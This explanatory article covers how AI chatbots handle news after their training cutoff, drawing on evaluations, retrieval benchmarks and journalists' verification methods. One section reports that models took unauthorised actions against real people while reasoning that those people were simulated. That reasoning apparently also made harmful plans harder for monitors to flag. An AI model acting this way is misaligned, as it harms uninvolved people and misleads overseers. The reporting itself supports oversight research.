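As a remedy, Google's *Prompt design strategies* advises developers who use Gemini 3 Flash to add the sentence "Remember it is 2026 this year" and to tell the model that its knowledge cutoff is January 2025. Kaufman's talk-show example suggests that giving a model the current date alone may not be enough.

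### Taking reality for a test

People who oversee AI systems run tests in artificial settings to predict what a model will do in real ones. They also monitor real use, partly by reading the model's reasoning. Both tasks become harder if the model treats the real world as a test.

*Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware* reports that Gemini sometimes took undesired actions more often when its reasoning described the setting as contrived. In these cases, it had typically treated the setting as a puzzle that called for unconventional methods, or as a "consequence-free simulation", and hadn't identified it as a test of its conduct. This contradicts a joke some commenters made on Kaufman's post, that constant suspicion would solve the problem of AI safety because a model that always suspects a test will always behave.

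A more serious case occurred in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. During a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions against real people who had nothing to do with the test, while stating that they were simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation without internet access and asked the model whether one of these people was real. In 12% of its answers, Mythos 5 gave the date, 2026, as a reason for concluding that the person was simulated, even though the model itself had only gone into use in June 2026.

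The date was a minor reason. The most common one, given in 90% of answers, was a file suggesting that the person used an AI coding tool, as many real programmers do. Every clearly invalid reason that the researchers catalogued supported the conclusion that the person was simulated, which would have allowed the model to continue. The model also often continued in situations where it said, when asked separately, that a real person would be harmed. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", and their evidence suggests that doubt about the date didn't drive the behaviour. This differs from Gemini's doubts about Kaufman's news results, which didn't serve to justify continuing with something harmful.

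Either way, the reasoning misleads whoever monitors it. Software that looks for harmful plans may fail to flag a plan that describes its target as simulated. Anthropic found that its monitor would probably have missed an earlier incident for this reason. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat undesired behaviour as evidence of a fault even when the model reasons that the setting is a simulation.

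The problem persists in newer models. In 89% of runs in the institute's simulated tests, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the other models. The results in those tests were in fact fabricated, but OpenAI has also reported simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal traffic from real use.

### "I have no record of it, so it did not happen"

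False denials rest on an argument from silence: there is no record of the event, so it did not happen. The argument works for events before a model's cutoff but not for later ones, and Bayes' rule shows how much difference the cutoff makes. The rule multiplies the odds of an event by a ratio that measures the strength of the evidence:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(evidence | it happened) / P(evidence | it did not happen)

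Suppose a user mentions the capture of a president, and before any evidence the chance of such an event is 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. The evidence is that the model's training data contains nothing about it.

If the claimed event is dated well before the cutoff, a real event would be missing from the training data perhaps 2% of the time, while an event that never happened would always be missing. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.02, and the probability that the event happened falls from 1% to about 0.02%, which makes a denial reasonable.

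If the event would have taken place after the cutoff, the training data contains no report of it whether or not it happened, so the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 1%.

The question itself is also evidence. People rarely ask why a president was captured unless they have heard that it happened. If they ask 200 times as often when it is true, odds of 1 to 99 become 200 to 99, a probability of about 67%.

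| Evidence counted | Ratio | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Silence, event before the cutoff | 0.02 | 0.02% |
| Silence, event after the cutoff | 1 | 1% |
| Silence after the cutoff, and the question | 200 | 67% |
| The same, with silence wrongly counted as before the cutoff | 4 | 4% |

The model in the last row gives the question its full weight but treats a recent event like an old one. It arrives at 4% instead of the correct 67%, so giving more weight to users' questions wouldn't by itself fix the mistake.

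These inputs are illustrative, and the results depend on them. If people ask about an event only 10 times as often when it is real, the question raises its probability to 9%. If they ask 1,000 times as often, it rises to 91%. The training cutoff isn't a sharp boundary, because training data is thin for the last months before it. If half of all such events from those months would be missing from the data, an event's absence only halves its probability, to about 0.5%.

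Developers can write the same mistake into their instructions. To keep Gemini 3 Flash to a set of supplied documents, Google suggests telling it that any fact missing from them is "completely untruthful" and "completely unsupported". A missing fact is unsupported by the documents, but it may still be true. The suggested text then sensibly requires the model to state that the information is not available.

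### The case for disbelief

The best defence of a sceptical model comes from David Hume's *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). Hume argued that we should weigh testimony against the improbability of what it reports, and believe in a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false. In the terms used above, an event with odds of 1 to 99 needs evidence with a ratio above 99 to become more likely than not, and a stranger's question may not be that strong.

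Hoaxes lower the probability that an event is real when a user asks about it. A false report that spreads widely prompts the same questions as a true one, and startling events attract false reports. Suppose that a convincing hoax about a captured president is three times as common as a real capture and prompts just as many questions. Then only 25% of the people who ask are asking about a real event, even if everyone who asks has seen a report. Some users also try to trick chatbots, as Gemini's replies accused Karpathy of doing.

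This is a good argument for caution, but it doesn't justify ChatGPT's answer to *Wired*. At 25%, a flat denial is wrong one time in four. The argument also supports checking, since a search takes little effort and a report from an established news agency is much stronger evidence than a question.

Hume described an Indian prince who refused to believe the first accounts he heard of frost. Hume thought the prince was right to demand strong testimony, but added that someone who has only lived in a hot climate has no experience of what water does in a cold one. The reports therefore didn't contradict the prince's experience. A model is in a similar position with reports of events after its cutoff, because its training data doesn't cover that period.

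Having models trust questions more would reduce false denials, but it would also lead them to accept more false premises, which are untrue statements built into questions. If someone invented a prime minister's resignation and asked for the reasons, the model would give it the same 67% probability as a real one. A model that accepts any premise it rates above 50% would then explain a resignation that never took place.

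A question about why a president was captured can be evidence that the capture probably happened, but even if it did, the question contains no information about the motive, the casualties or who is now in charge. A model that accepts the event and then answers "why" from memory avoids a false denial but confabulates the explanation. A better answer leaves the premise open until a search finds evidence, and takes the details from the search results.

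### Memory against retrieved evidence

After a search, the model has to weigh the results against what it learned in training. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, measured how seven models do this. They first asked each model repeatedly, without evidence, whether a claim was true, and counted the model as confident if it gave the same verdict every time. They then supplied evidence and asked again.

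One part of the study used 3,995 true claims about events from 2024 and 2025, taken from Wikipedia's current events pages. All the events came after the models' training cutoffs, and all the models had judged the claims wrongly from memory. The researchers then gave them accurate evidence, so the models should have changed their verdicts. The other part drew on 10,866 older claims from fact-checking collections. When a model had judged a claim correctly, the researchers gave it misleading evidence, which GPT-4o had produced by swapping names in the real evidence or reversing its meaning. In this part, the model should have kept its verdict.

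The table gives the share of failures in each part. The second column of figures is calculated from each model's published accuracy before and after it saw the misleading evidence.

| Model | Rejected a true fresh claim despite accurate evidence | Gave up a correct verdict after misleading evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 3% | 69% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 30% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44% | 60% |
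| Mistral-7B | 64% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74% | 45% |
| Phi-4 | 75% | 51% |

Llama3-8B accepted nearly all the fresh events but was also the easiest to mislead. The trade-off isn't strict, since Phi-4 did badly on both measures and DeepSeek-V3 beat GPT-4o-mini on both. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected about three quarters of the true fresh claims even after reading accurate evidence for them. This resembles the forum complaints about Gemini 2.5, but Microsoft's Phi-4 did just as badly, so the cause may not be specific to Google.

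The first column of figures is an imperfect measure of good judgement because every fresh claim in it was true. A model that answers "true" whenever it sees any evidence would get a perfect score. Llama3-8B's 3% may partly reflect this, given how often it also accepted misleading evidence. Sun and colleagues also required a verdict of true or false and left out cases in which a model declined to answer, so the figures don't show how often a model would normally have said it couldn't confirm a claim.

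Models often treated new information differently from corrections to old information. When given accurate evidence, Llama3-8B corrected 95% of its confident errors about fresh events but only 31% of those about older claims. Phi-4 corrected more of its confident errors about older claims (43%) than about fresh events (24%). Testing a model on old facts can therefore give the wrong idea of how it will handle today's news.

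Larger models did better within the one family the researchers compared. Each model's score was the rate at which it accepted corrections minus the rate at which misleading evidence swayed it, so a score below zero means misleading evidence swayed the model more often than accurate evidence did. The smallest Llama3 models scored below zero, and the 70-billion-parameter version scored 0.50. Most of the models in the study are small or old by late-2026 standards, and current ones may do better.

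Sun and colleagues also tried choosing automatically between memory and evidence. Their software prompts the model about a claim five times from memory and five times with the evidence, and measures how much the answers vary in each set. It keeps the answer from memory if that set is clearly more stable, and otherwise uses the evidence. Averaged over accurate and misleading evidence, the method was 57% to 63% accurate on the six models they tried, compared with 50% for guessing. It has a further drawback for recent events, because a model whose training data ended too early to include an event can deny it just as firmly every time.

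## Searching the web for news hours old

Sun and colleagues gave their models the evidence to weigh, but a chatbot in everyday use has to find its own, usually by searching the web. This often works well, and when it fails, it is usually because the chatbot hasn't found the right page.

A chatbot takes six steps to produce an answer from a search, and fresh news can cause trouble at each one.

1. It decides whether to search. If the software wrongly treats the question as one that the training data can answer, nothing newer reaches the model.
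2. It writes a query. A model that takes the year to be 2024 may add "2024" to the search terms, and a mistake in the user's question can carry over too.
3. A search engine ranks the pages it finds. It may not have indexed a report from the past hour, and older pages on the same subject have had more time to attract links.
4. The model reads passages from the top pages. It has to work out the date of each one and which details belong to the event in question.
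5. It composes an answer. Two death tolls published six hours apart can both be accurate for their time, but an answer that mixes them is misleading.
6. It cites its sources. A link can lead to a page that lacks the fact, or to no page at all.

### Deciding to search

Searching costs money and keeps the user waiting, so chatbots don't do it for every question. According to CJR, automated routing systems decide whether to search based on signals in the prompt and its context, and AI companies don't disclose how these systems work.

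On 3 January, ChatGPT wrongly told *Wired* that Maduro had not been captured. Two days later, the Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center thinks the error came from "inconsistent decisions about when to activate Web search tools" rather than old training data.

The repeated test on 5 January is only weak evidence about ChatGPT's decision to search, because other things had changed by then. Search engines had two more days of coverage, and OpenAI may have altered the product, as Gary Marcus suspected. ChatGPT might also have searched on the morning of the raid and dismissed the results, as Gemini 3 did with other news. To isolate the decision, someone would have had to ask the question many times that morning and record how often ChatGPT searched.

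The Tow Center also objected to *Wired*'s phrase "expected behavior". *Wired* had reminded readers that AI platforms are likely to be "stuck in the past", which the Tow Center said leaves users to anticipate a routing decision they can't see or control. It called the failure a "product defect" because the companies advertise search as the way to keep answers current. OpenAI says in its marketing that ChatGPT "will choose to search the Web based on what you ask", and Perplexity promises content from the web in real time.

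The Tow Center has the stronger argument when a company makes that promise. The errors are still faults, even though *Wired* was right that people should expect them. "Expected behavior" would fairly describe a model running without a search tool.

### Six chatbots and the day's BBC news

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots with web search switched on, so its results mostly concern the later steps. Stanford HAI's figures on same-day news came from this study.

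Each day from 9 to 22 February 2026, the researchers collected the top 15 articles from each of six BBC services: US & Canada, Arabic, Hindi, Russian, Turkish and the French-language Afrique. Local journalists write for these services, so the articles aren't translated from an English feed. Gemini 3 Flash then wrote 25 questions a day for each service, 2,100 in all. Every question stated the date, asked for an exact detail such as a figure, place or quotation, and offered five options. One asked which city had hosted the second round of US-brokered peace talks between Russia and Ukraine. The wrong options included near misses, such as a similar number. Six chatbots answered all the questions, typically within 24 hours of the article's publication.

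| Chatbot | All six services | US & Canada | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 96.6% | 90.0% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 96.9% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 96.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 95.7% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 88.6% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 74.3% | 54.6% |

These scores are a large advance. On RealTimeQA, an earlier test based on weekly news quizzes, the best systems reached about 60% in 2022 and the low 80s in 2024, although the questions differ too much for a close comparison. Gemini 3 Flash's first place is less certain, because it also wrote the questions and beat Grok 4 by less than one point.

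Suzgun and colleagues then switched search off for the US & Canada questions. Accuracy fell by 31 percentage points for GPT-5, the least affected model, and by 46 for Grok 4, the most affected. Grok 4 went from getting about one of the 25 questions wrong each day to getting twelve wrong.

Even without search, the models got 51% to 61% of the questions right, compared with 20% for blind guessing. Many questions were about new developments in familiar subjects, so a model could make an informed guess. Others asked for background facts included in a new article. One Turkish question, from a story about a mayor's resignation, asked when the mayor's district had separated from a neighbouring one. So although the 95% scores are for questions about articles published that day, some of the facts tested were much older.

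Choosing from five options is also easier than answering without them. On 6 April, the researchers put one day's questions to the chatbots in both forms. On 850 matched pairs, accuracy was 87% with options and 70% to 71% without, depending on which of three AI models graded the answers. The average drop was 16 to 17 points, with individual drops ranging from about 11 for Gemini 3 Pro to 22 for GPT-4o mini. The chatbots ranked in the same order in both forms. The graders marked replies such as "I could not find" as wrong, so part of the drop may come from chatbots declining to answer, which harms a reader much less than a wrong figure does.

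The BBC is a favourable case because search engines index it well. Stories in a small local newspaper would probably be harder to find. The test also lasted only two weeks. No human readers answered the same questions, so we don't know how well a person with a search engine would have done.

### Finding the right page

Suzgun and colleagues had three AI models sort the six chatbots' 1,497 errors into eight types. At least two of the three models agreed on the type for 90.6% of the errors, but all three agreed for only 54.5%.

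| Type of error | Share | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval failure | 38.8% | The chatbot found nothing relevant, or too little |
| Source divergence | 32.7% | It found a page on the same subject with different details |
| Answer formatting | 9.2% | It found the right information but gave an unreadable answer |
| Inference override | 8.2% | It put its own reasoning or earlier beliefs above the evidence |
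| Entity misbinding | 4.5% | It attributed a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place |
| Reading comprehension | 3.3% | It misread the right source |
| Temporal misalignment | 1.8% | It confused dates or gave outdated information |
| Qualifier binding | 1.5% | It dropped or misapplied a word such as "proposed" |

Retrieval failure and source divergence make up 71.5% of the errors. Suzgun and colleagues conclude that the main weakness is retrieval rather than reasoning. They acknowledge that the two overlap, because the model helps write the query and choose the sources.

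The weaker chatbots made most of these errors. Based on the accuracy figures, GPT-4o mini made about 650 and GPT-5 about 315, so these two OpenAI models account for nearly two thirds of the total. Inference overrides made up 21% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors, compared with 6% to 10% for the other models. This may be related to Gemini 3's tendency to treat search results as fiction.

A chatbot's answer can be classed as source divergence and still be right about the world. A BBC Hindi article gave India's share of the world's merchant mariners as 7%, while English-language maritime sources give 10% to 12%. Models found the English-language figure and reported it accurately. Their answers misstated what the BBC article said, but the test doesn't show which figure is correct. Similarly, one article gave the length of the India-Bangladesh border as 2,500 miles, and the scoring penalised the more exact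 4,096 kilometres. Some errors in the table may therefore be disagreements between published sources.

All six chatbots did worst in Hindi, with an average score of 79%, compared with 89% to 91% for the other services. They wrote fluent Hindi, but their searches often led to English pages with different details. For Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Scores in French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish were all within 2.4 points of English.

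Part of the Hindi gap may come from the test itself. BBC Hindi publishes more local, transport and education stories, and the chatbots did worse on these in every language. The researchers also sent all their queries from servers in the United States, where search engines may favour English results, so a user in India might get better answers.

Searching in the user's own language can cause different problems. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, describes a Mandarin question about a petition to impeach Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te. DeepSeek falsely answered that more than a third of the population had signed, and cited the Mandarin site of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet.

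A search can also miss an article because its publisher doesn't allow AI companies to collect it. The BBC blocks many of their crawlers, the programs that gather web pages. Grok 4 credited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. Suzgun and colleagues suggest that Grok's higher figure may reflect looser crawling practices rather than better search. Claude still got 90% of the questions right, so other sites must have carried most of the facts. Other sites would be less likely to have the facts in the first hour of an exclusive story.

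### Questions that contain a mistake

People misremember news stories and repeat some of their mistakes in questions. To test how chatbots handle such questions, Suzgun and colleagues altered one fact in each of 100 questions about US and Canadian news and added a sixth answer option, "Insufficient information to answer".

One question asked what percentage of Project 2025, a conservative policy plan, the White House had started or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The BBC article attributed its figure of 53% to another group, the Center for Progressive Reform. Another question asked who the six survivors of an avalanche near Lake Tahoe were, but described the nine people who died. Each of the five answer options added up to nine people, so a model could have caught this mistake without searching.

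The four chatbots in this test scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions. On the altered ones, they scored 19% to 70%.

| Chatbot | Flagged or corrected the false premise | Chose the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

GPT-5's 19% is close to the 17% expected from guessing among six options. GPT-5 accepted 64% of the false premises. Suzgun and colleagues describe such a model as taking the user's version of events as true and then looking for material that fits it. For example, the search query "Heritage Foundation Project 2025 percentage completed" already contains the mistake.

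The researchers argue that noticing a false premise and finding the right answer are partly separate abilities. Claude flagged 78% of the false premises but chose the right answer only 46% of the time. Grok 4 flagged fewer but got more answers right, which the researchers attribute to its searches finding the correct facts.

The scoring makes this hard to judge. Suzgun and colleagues say a model could succeed by rejecting the premise or recovering the true facts, but they also count only abstaining as a right answer. On the Heritage Foundation question, a chatbot that explained the misattribution and then chose 53% would have been marked wrong, even though it would have told the user everything they needed. The last column may therefore partly measure how readily a model chose "Insufficient information to answer". GPT-5's low rate of flagging false premises is a problem either way.

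The test was also small and only in English. With 100 questions, each percentage could be off by up to about ten points. Suzgun and colleagues treat the test as suggestive rather than as a measure of everyday performance.

Chatbots did better in an August 2026 test, in which NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions to six popular chatbots and four search engines. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots mostly rejected false stories spread by foreign states. The AI summaries above search results did less well but still rejected most of them. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) gives an example from June, when Russia shelled the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra monastery and pro-Kremlin accounts blamed Ukraine. All the chatbots recognized the false premise in the question "Why did Ukraine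 bomb the monastery?"

Newer models may explain some of the improvement, but the false premises were also easier to check. News reports about the shelling of a famous monastery focus on who shelled it, so almost any relevant page will contradict a question that gets this wrong. But a page about Project 2025 is unlikely to mention that a particular figure did not come from the Heritage Foundation.

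### Reading, composing and citing

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study led by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists graded whole answers rather than multiple-choice responses, which can't show how well a chatbot combines and credits its sources. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. The 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers without being told which chatbot had produced them.

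Reviewers found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy problems at 20% and missing context at 14%. An accuracy problem counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

Some answers were wrong even though the chatbot had found the right information. Copilot named Francis as the current pope and, in the same answer, gave the date of his death. Others were wrong because the chatbot relied on an outdated page. Copilot reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006.

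The Finnish broadcaster Yle observed that chatbots often combine articles from different dates into one misleading account. This may be why they did badly on the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake. 47% of those answers had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. The earthquake had happened two months earlier, but pages with earlier tolls were still online.

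In one answer, Perplexity treated a lack of search results as evidence that something hadn't happened, much as other answers had treated gaps in training data. It found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he hadn't.

Journalists found significant sourcing issues in 72% of Gemini's answers, compared with 15% to 24% for the other chatbots. In 42% of its answers, Gemini gave no link to a specific page. It also often credited a broadcaster but linked to someone else's site or gave no link. The prompts may have encouraged this, because each one asked the chatbot to use a particular broadcaster's sources where possible.

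The Tow Center had found similar faults in February 2025. For CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, it gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked them for each article's headline, publisher, date and link. The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, although a Google search for any of the excerpts returned the original article in the first three results. Across 200 prompts, 154 of Grok 3's citations led to error pages. Some tools cited copies of articles on sites such as Yahoo News instead of the originals.

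The presence of a citation is a poor guide to an answer's accuracy. In the BBC news test, GPT-5 included a link in 98% of its answers and came fifth out of six, while Gemini 3 Pro included one in 85% and came third.

### Why the error rates differ

Forum AI's chief executive, Campbell Brown, used to run news partnerships at Meta. The company's *Introducing NewsBench* gives results, published in May 2026, for 12,542 answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok on subjects including politics, foreign affairs, the economy and healthcare. About 30% contained at least one factual error. For questions about elections, the share was nearly 36%, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), and 90% of the answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources.

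| | Suzgun and colleagues | EBU | Forum AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Pick an exact detail from five options | Answer in free text | Answer in free text |
| Grader | Answer key from BBC articles | 271 journalists | AI judges calibrated to experts |
| What counts as a failure | A wrong option | A significant issue of any kind | A factual error, a partisan lean or a poor source |
| Main result | 12% wrong | 45% with a significant issue | 30% with a factual error |

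Long answers give a chatbot more chances to make a mistake. If it gets each detail right 95% of the time and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in an answer with *n* details is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 5% for one detail and 30% for seven. A chatbot could therefore do very well in Suzgun and colleagues' evaluation and badly in Forum AI's, even if it is equally accurate about each fact in both.

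The results are closer if we compare only factual accuracy in free-text answers. The EBU's journalists found significant accuracy problems in 20% of answers. On the one day Suzgun and colleagues removed the answer options, their graders marked 29% to 30% of answers wrong, close to Forum AI's 30%. The match is partly a coincidence, because Forum AI counted any factual error in a longer answer, while Suzgun and colleagues' graders checked a single detail.

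The EBU's 45% figure is also limited evidence about breaking news, because the organisers had to choose their questions well in advance and few of the stories were still developing quickly. The models tested are also old; ChatGPT, for example, was running GPT-4o. In a comparison limited to the BBC's own evaluations, the share of answers with significant issues had already fallen from 51% to 37% in about six months.

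The studies disagree more sharply about which chatbots are best. Forum AI found factual errors in 9% of ChatGPT's answers, 25% of Gemini's, 41% of Claude's and 43% of Grok's. In the BBC news test, Grok 4 came second and GPT-5 fifth. OpenAI had released newer models by the time of Forum AI's study, which mentions GPT-5.5, but that doesn't explain why Grok ranked near the top in one study and at the bottom in the other. Answer length might explain it, since a longer answer has more details to get wrong.

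The graders are another possible cause. Forum AI adjusted its AI judges until they agreed with a consensus of experts 86% of the time. The remaining 14% disagreement is higher than ChatGPT's error rate, so small differences between chatbots may not mean much. Anthropic said it would welcome the chance to review the underlying data. The EBU's graders were human, but their employers have a stake in the matter because they want AI companies to give them more control over how their journalism is used.

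Forum AI's examples suggest that many of the errors would be hard for a user to spot. One stock price was off by a few dollars, and one market date was off by a day. Claude attributed two quotations to Representative Raúl Grijalva, who had died months earlier, although NPR had attributed them to Adelita Grijalva. Claude made mistakes even though it had the best average score for source quality.

### Does search solve the cutoff problem?

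When a chatbot can read today's news, the date its training data ends may not matter for prominent stories in English. In the test on such stories, Grok 4 got about half the questions right from its training data alone and 97% with search.

Voting information should also be easy to get right, because election dates and rules are settled and officials publish them online. CyberScoop describes a study in which two models' error rates dropped to zero in 2026 follow-up tests covering Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan. But when the researchers asked ChatGPT who was running in primaries for governor, 88.9% of its lists were incomplete. Answers linked to a state election website less than 40% of the time.

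*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), an audit by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, found more errors. It rated 29% of answers to general questions in English as incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, and 12% as misleading enough that they could affect someone's ability to vote. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the date of the 2026 election as 4 November, a day late.

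States United's *AI and Elections* points out that deadlines, polling places and candidate lists vary by state, county and precinct and change with every election. A search can easily return an official page for the wrong year or place. This is the same problem as source divergence in the BBC news test, and it can affect models with recent cutoffs as much as those with old ones.

Search may also make a chatbot less likely to decline a question it can't answer well. NewsGuard (2025) compared how chatbots handled false news claims in August 2024 and in August 2025, by which time they had gained access to live web results. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* reports that refusals fell from 31% to zero, while the share of answers that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%.

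If the remaining answers all avoided the false claim, their share rose from 51% to 65%. The 31-point drop in refusals would then match a 14-point rise in acceptable answers and a 17-point rise in false ones. Search may not be the only cause, because the models also changed during that year, and the NPR test suggests that chatbots have improved since. Still, users who got a false answer in 2025 had less reason to look elsewhere than users who got a refusal in 2024.

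## How journalists verify a report before there is a record

In the first hours after an event, much of the reliable information a web search returns comes from journalists, who have to decide what to publish without a settled record to check it against. They use **verification**, a procedure for working out which statements are safe to publish, based on where the information came from and how the source got it.

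Journalists often confirm a narrower statement than the original claim. When Trump posted at 4:21am on 3 January 2026 that US forces had captured Maduro, an editor in London had no direct way to confirm the capture, but could confirm in seconds that Trump had announced it. "Trump says US forces have captured Maduro" was safe to publish hours before Maduro was in custody in New York, because it would have been accurate even if there had been no capture.

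### From the first claim to the correction

Reuters' *Standards & Values* and the Associated Press' *Statement of News Values and Principles* (2024) set out the rules of two large news agencies, and deal mostly with people as sources. The *Verification Handbook*, a 2014 manual from the European Journalism Centre, covers pictures and posts from the public. Its checklists also appear in *A Guide to Verifying Digital Content in Emergencies*, from the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN). Together, these documents describe about seven steps, which a reporter may go back and forth between.

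A reporter starts by tracing the claim to its origin. The handbook advises assuming at first that a post is inaccurate or copied from another context, then looking for the earliest version. For a photograph, the reporter runs a reverse image search to find other copies online, the largest of which is usually the original. The American broadcaster PBS also wants its producers to check that news taken from another outlet's account really came from that outlet.

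Next, the reporter asks how the source knows. The handbook suggests asking "How do you know that?" and "How else do you know that?" A doctor who counted the bodies in a hospital and an official who heard the number on television may give the same death toll, but only the doctor knows it directly. An older edition of the Associated Press rules told reporters to ask how a source knew before agreeing to use the source anonymously. Direct knowledge isn't enough, because witnesses can misremember and they see only part of an event.

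The reporter then looks for a second source. Reuters tells its journalists that two or more sources are better than one, and publishes news from a single anonymous source only in exceptional cases, with special authorisation. The Associated Press routinely requires more than one source when sources are anonymous, and holds the story while reporters look for another. The second source must have its own access to the facts, since someone repeating the first source doesn't confirm the report.

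The Associated Press is even more careful with other outlets' anonymous sources. Its reporters must try to get the information on the record or at least confirm it themselves. On 3 January, Reuters cited four unnamed sources who said Delcy Rodríguez was in Russia. Under these rules, an Associated Press editor couldn't have repeated the claim just because Reuters had reported it, whereas a chatbot with a search tool would typically repeat it and add a link.

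Reporters need to check where and when an image was taken. The handbook's methods include comparing street signs, number plates and buildings with satellite pictures, and comparing the weather in the image with that day's weather reports. If reporters can reach the photographer, the handbook recommends asking for pictures taken just before and after.

These methods work best on real photographs with false captions, which were the main problem in 2014. An AI-generated picture of Maduro's arrest has no earlier version, so a reverse image search that finds nothing doesn't show that the picture is real. Image generators can also produce the pictures "before and after". In its guidance on generative AI, the Associated Press still recommends the reverse search, but tells journalists not to use material if they have any doubt about its authenticity.

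Reporters also approach the people concerned. The Associated Press requires its reporters to make significant efforts to reach anyone a story portrays negatively and to give them reasonable time to answer. This is partly for fairness, but it also tests the story, because those people may have documents or a convincing denial. Reuters asks its journalists to try to disprove their own stories. Sometimes the other side confirms part of a claim without meaning to. Rodríguez had no reason to support Trump's account, but when she demanded proof that Maduro was alive, she made it clear that her government no longer had him.

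The Associated Press' *When is it OK to use anonymous sources* requires attribution for any disputable fact that its journalists didn't witness, gather or confirm themselves. "A source" is not an acceptable description, but "a senior official in the British Foreign Office" is, because readers can judge whether such a person would know. Reuters also wants its journalists to be explicit about what they don't know. Both agencies avoid reporting rumours, but Reuters makes an exception when a rumour is moving a financial market so violently that readers need to know why.

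The last step is to correct mistakes openly. The Associated Press labels every correction as a correction and bans softer words such as "clarifies". If the error is from a previous day, it asks the outlets that used the story to carry the correction. An outlet that ignores the request leaves the error online, where a chatbot's search can find it.

### Grading the source and the report separately

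Reporters usually weigh sources informally, while intelligence services record their assessments. British naval intelligence developed one system for this, the Admiralty code, around the time of the Second World War, and NATO later adopted it. The code gives each report a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its content.

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the report |
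|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

An analyst might give the source of Trump's post about the capture a C, because a government announcing its own military success knows the facts but has an interest in how they look. At 4:21am, with little other evidence, the content might get a 3. Rodríguez's demand for proof of life would raise it to 2, and Maduro's arrival in custody in New York would raise it to 1, taking the full grade from C3 to C1 within a day. The source would stay at C because one accurate announcement is little evidence of its general reliability.

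The Reuters dispatch about Rodríguez could reasonably get a B3 rating, because Reuters is usually reliable but other reports placed her in Caracas. The pictures of Maduro under escort came from social media accounts that few people could assess, so an analyst might have rated them F6 at first, then F5 once fact-checkers found the signature of Google's image generator in them.

The code also describes the error in ChatGPT's false denial to *Wired*. ChatGPT answered as if the report were a 5, which means probably false. A report of an event after the model's cutoff should get a 6, which is next to 5 in the table but means that no judgement has been made.

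Analysts don't always assign the two grades independently. Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968), in *Certitude Judgments in an Operational Environment*, studied reports from US Army exercises and found that most got matching grades, such as B2. When a claim is graded credible because its source is trusted, the second grade adds little information. The top number, "Confirmed by other sources", can also mislead, since the sources may all have copied the same mistake.

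### What reporters do under pressure

Everyday checking is less uniform than agencies' written rules. Shapiro, Brin and colleagues (2013), in *Verification as a Strategic Ritual*, interviewed 28 Canadian newspaper journalists about how they had checked their stories. Some tried to corroborate almost everything, but many others took most care over names, figures and other concrete details. That is sensible when time is short, because the spelling of a name is easy to check and embarrassing to get wrong, but it can leave a story's main claim less thoroughly checked than its details. The study relied on the journalists' own accounts, which may overstate how carefully they checked.

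Verification also takes time, especially when a claim is false. *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* (Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues, 2016) examined 330 rumours from Twitter conversations about nine news stories, including the Charlie Hebdo attack in Paris. Journalists who followed the stories classed 159 as true and 68 as false, while 103 were never resolved. True rumours typically took about two hours to resolve, and false ones took more than 14 hours.

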